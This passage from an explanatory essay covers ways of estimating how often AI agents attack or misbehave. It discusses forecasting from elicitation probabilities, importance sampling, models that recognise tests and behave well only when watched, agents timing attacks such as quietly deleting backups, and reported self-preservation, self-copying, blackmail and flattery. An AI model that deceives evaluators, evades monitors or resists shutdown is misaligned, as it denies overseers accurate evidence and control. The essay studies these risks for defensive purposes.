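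Being within a factor of ten is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it's a wide range for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. If the forecast is one attack in ten years, the true rate could be anywhere from one a year to one a century.

The operators of an agent care less about the single worst query than about the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, this chance is

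1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk from many queries can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting harmful behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries, they were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

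A second experiment is closer to the problem of one-shot attacks, because nobody asked the model for anything harmful. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. They used tests in which no prompt made the model favour the harmful option to forecast the highest probability of choosing it in a larger set of prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.14 on average. This is some evidence that the method can forecast misconduct that nobody requested. But as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended situations.

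The method seems well suited to random lapses whose probability varies fairly smoothly across situations, but it is much less suited to a model that chooses when to attack. Suppose a model always attacks when it sees that no backup is left, never attacks otherwise, and meets such a situation once in a million. In a test of 1,000 situations, the ten highest elicitation probabilities would almost certainly all be zero, so the method would have no trend to extrapolate.

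### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Directly measuring the probability that a prompt elicits a rare behavior takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been through safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

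To avoid taking so many samples, they use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the chance of rare events. They adjust the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, while the original gives it once in 100,000 times. Each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. If the answer appears in 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version, the estimate for the original is 50 × 0.0001 ÷ 500, or one in 100,000.

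Angell and colleagues' method gave roughly the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate.

They also had another model slightly reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The new wording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. If agents are similarly sensitive, good behavior in a test may be poor evidence of how they will behave when the same situation is described in slightly different words.

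Estimates from many queries were more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict, fairly accurately, how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. This was easier than a real forecast because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. The researchers had also split a single set of requests at random, so the two groups were bound to be alike.

This technique would be hard to apply to a one-shot attack by an agent. It needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which outputs are harmful. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before they answer, whereas an agent's attack might take many steps. Each sample's weight in the estimate would have to be multiplied across all those steps, which could let a few unusual samples dominate. The unsafe version of the model also has to produce the same attacks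 as the original. If adjusting the model made it delete databases openly, the samples might never include the quieter attack of shortening how long a storage service keeps deleted files.

### What if the model can tell a test from real use?

Both forecasting methods assume that the test queries are a fair sample of the queries the model will get in use. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, but they note that users may put models to new uses and that adversaries may adapt their queries. The same problem arises for the rule of three if operators test an agent on small practice databases and then give it the company's live records, because the clean trials come from a different kind of work.

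New kinds of work are a problem even with an honest model, but a model that can recognise tests is a worse one. If it chooses when to attack, it would behave well in the trials that operators use as evidence. Suppose it mistakes a share f of the tests for real use and never attacks in the others. If its attack rate in real use is p, the chance of a clean record over n tests is (1 − fp)^n, and the highest plausible value of p becomes 3/(f × n).

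| Share of tests the model mistakes for real use | Highest plausible attack rate after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| None | 100% |

In the last row, the 3,000 trials provide no evidence about the attack rate, and 3 billion trials wouldn't either. Operators don't know f, and it probably falls as models improve.

This is already a practical problem. Casper and Mindermann describe tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of AI models. The model's output often included statements that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. If a model detected tests but its output didn't show this, evaluators would find it harder to tell that the results were unreliable. It isn't clear how reliably future models will be able to recognise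 well-designed tests.

Researchers are trying to remove the clues that reveal a test to the agent and to make evaluations harder to game. Operators could also replay situations recorded from real work and let the agent propose a command without running it. An agent might still recognise a replay, for instance if the dates don't match something it can look up.

A hold provides better evidence because the agent proposes each held command during real work, so there is no artificial test to recognise. If reviewers examined all 292,000 irreversible commands in a year and found none harmful, the attack rate would probably be below about one in 97,000. That still allows three attacks in the following year. The result also applies only to an agent whose commands are held. An attacker that knew about the hold might be waiting for the operators to remove it, so a year without harmful commands would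 be a poor reason to remove it.

Tests can still give a fair estimate of how often random lapses happen, unless something found only in real work sets them off.

Estimates of the miss rate have a similar weakness, because they are reliable only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. Suppose operators have planted the kinds of attack that would make up half of all real attacks, but nobody has thought of the other kinds. If the safeguards have caught all 50 planted attacks, the miss rate is probably below 5.8% for the kinds that were planted, but it could be as high as 100% for the rest. The overall miss rate could therefore be as high as 53%.

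Tests can miss even behaviour that isn't rare. Casper and Mindermann give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly did not detect how strongly the model flattered its users. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them. The worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### What have control experiments found?

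Control experiments mostly measure the miss rate. Researchers typically get a model to attack while safeguards are in place, so they don't have to wait for a rare attack to happen by itself. The results below are only an outline, taken from broad reviews.

Monitoring is useful, and nearly all developers of the most advanced models use it, but Casper and Mindermann warn that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to deliberate evasion. They also warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less reliable. If operators retrained the server agent after every flag, the number of flags might therefore fall without any drop in attacks.

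Developers combine several safeguards because each has weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review, calls this defence-in-depth in its second update. It also notes important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, partly because AI develops too quickly for researchers to collect systematic data under realistic conditions.

Combined safeguards should be judged by the chance that an attack gets past all of them. Casper and Mindermann treat measuring the joint success of several safeguards as a goal for research. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the miss rates assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a monitor and an auditor each catch all of 29 planted attacks. Each miss rate is then probably below 10%, and multiplying these limits gives 1% after only 58 tests. But if the two make the same mistakes, the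 joint miss rate could be close to 10%. To show that it is below 1% without assuming independence, operators would have to send about 300 planted attacks through both safeguards together and see every one stopped.

There is even less evidence on rare attacks. In controlled experiments, some models have tried to avoid shutdown, copy themselves elsewhere or blackmail someone, but only under specific circumstances. Researchers chose those circumstances to provoke the behaviour, so the experiments show that it is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Casper and Mindermann describe finding rare or suppressed capabilities as an open problem, and they conclude that established methods can't give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risk. Their review therefore doesn't support any particular catch rate for rare attacks.

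Engineers can try to prove that some safeguards work instead of testing them this way. Casper and Mindermann mention formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that software has a certain property. Researchers can't yet use it to give strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave, but it could apply to the software around a model. For example, engineers might prove that none of the server agent's keys allows it to delete the last backup. If its assumptions held, the proof would cover every attempt with those keys, however rare and well timed, but not an attempt with a key that the agent found in somebody else's file.
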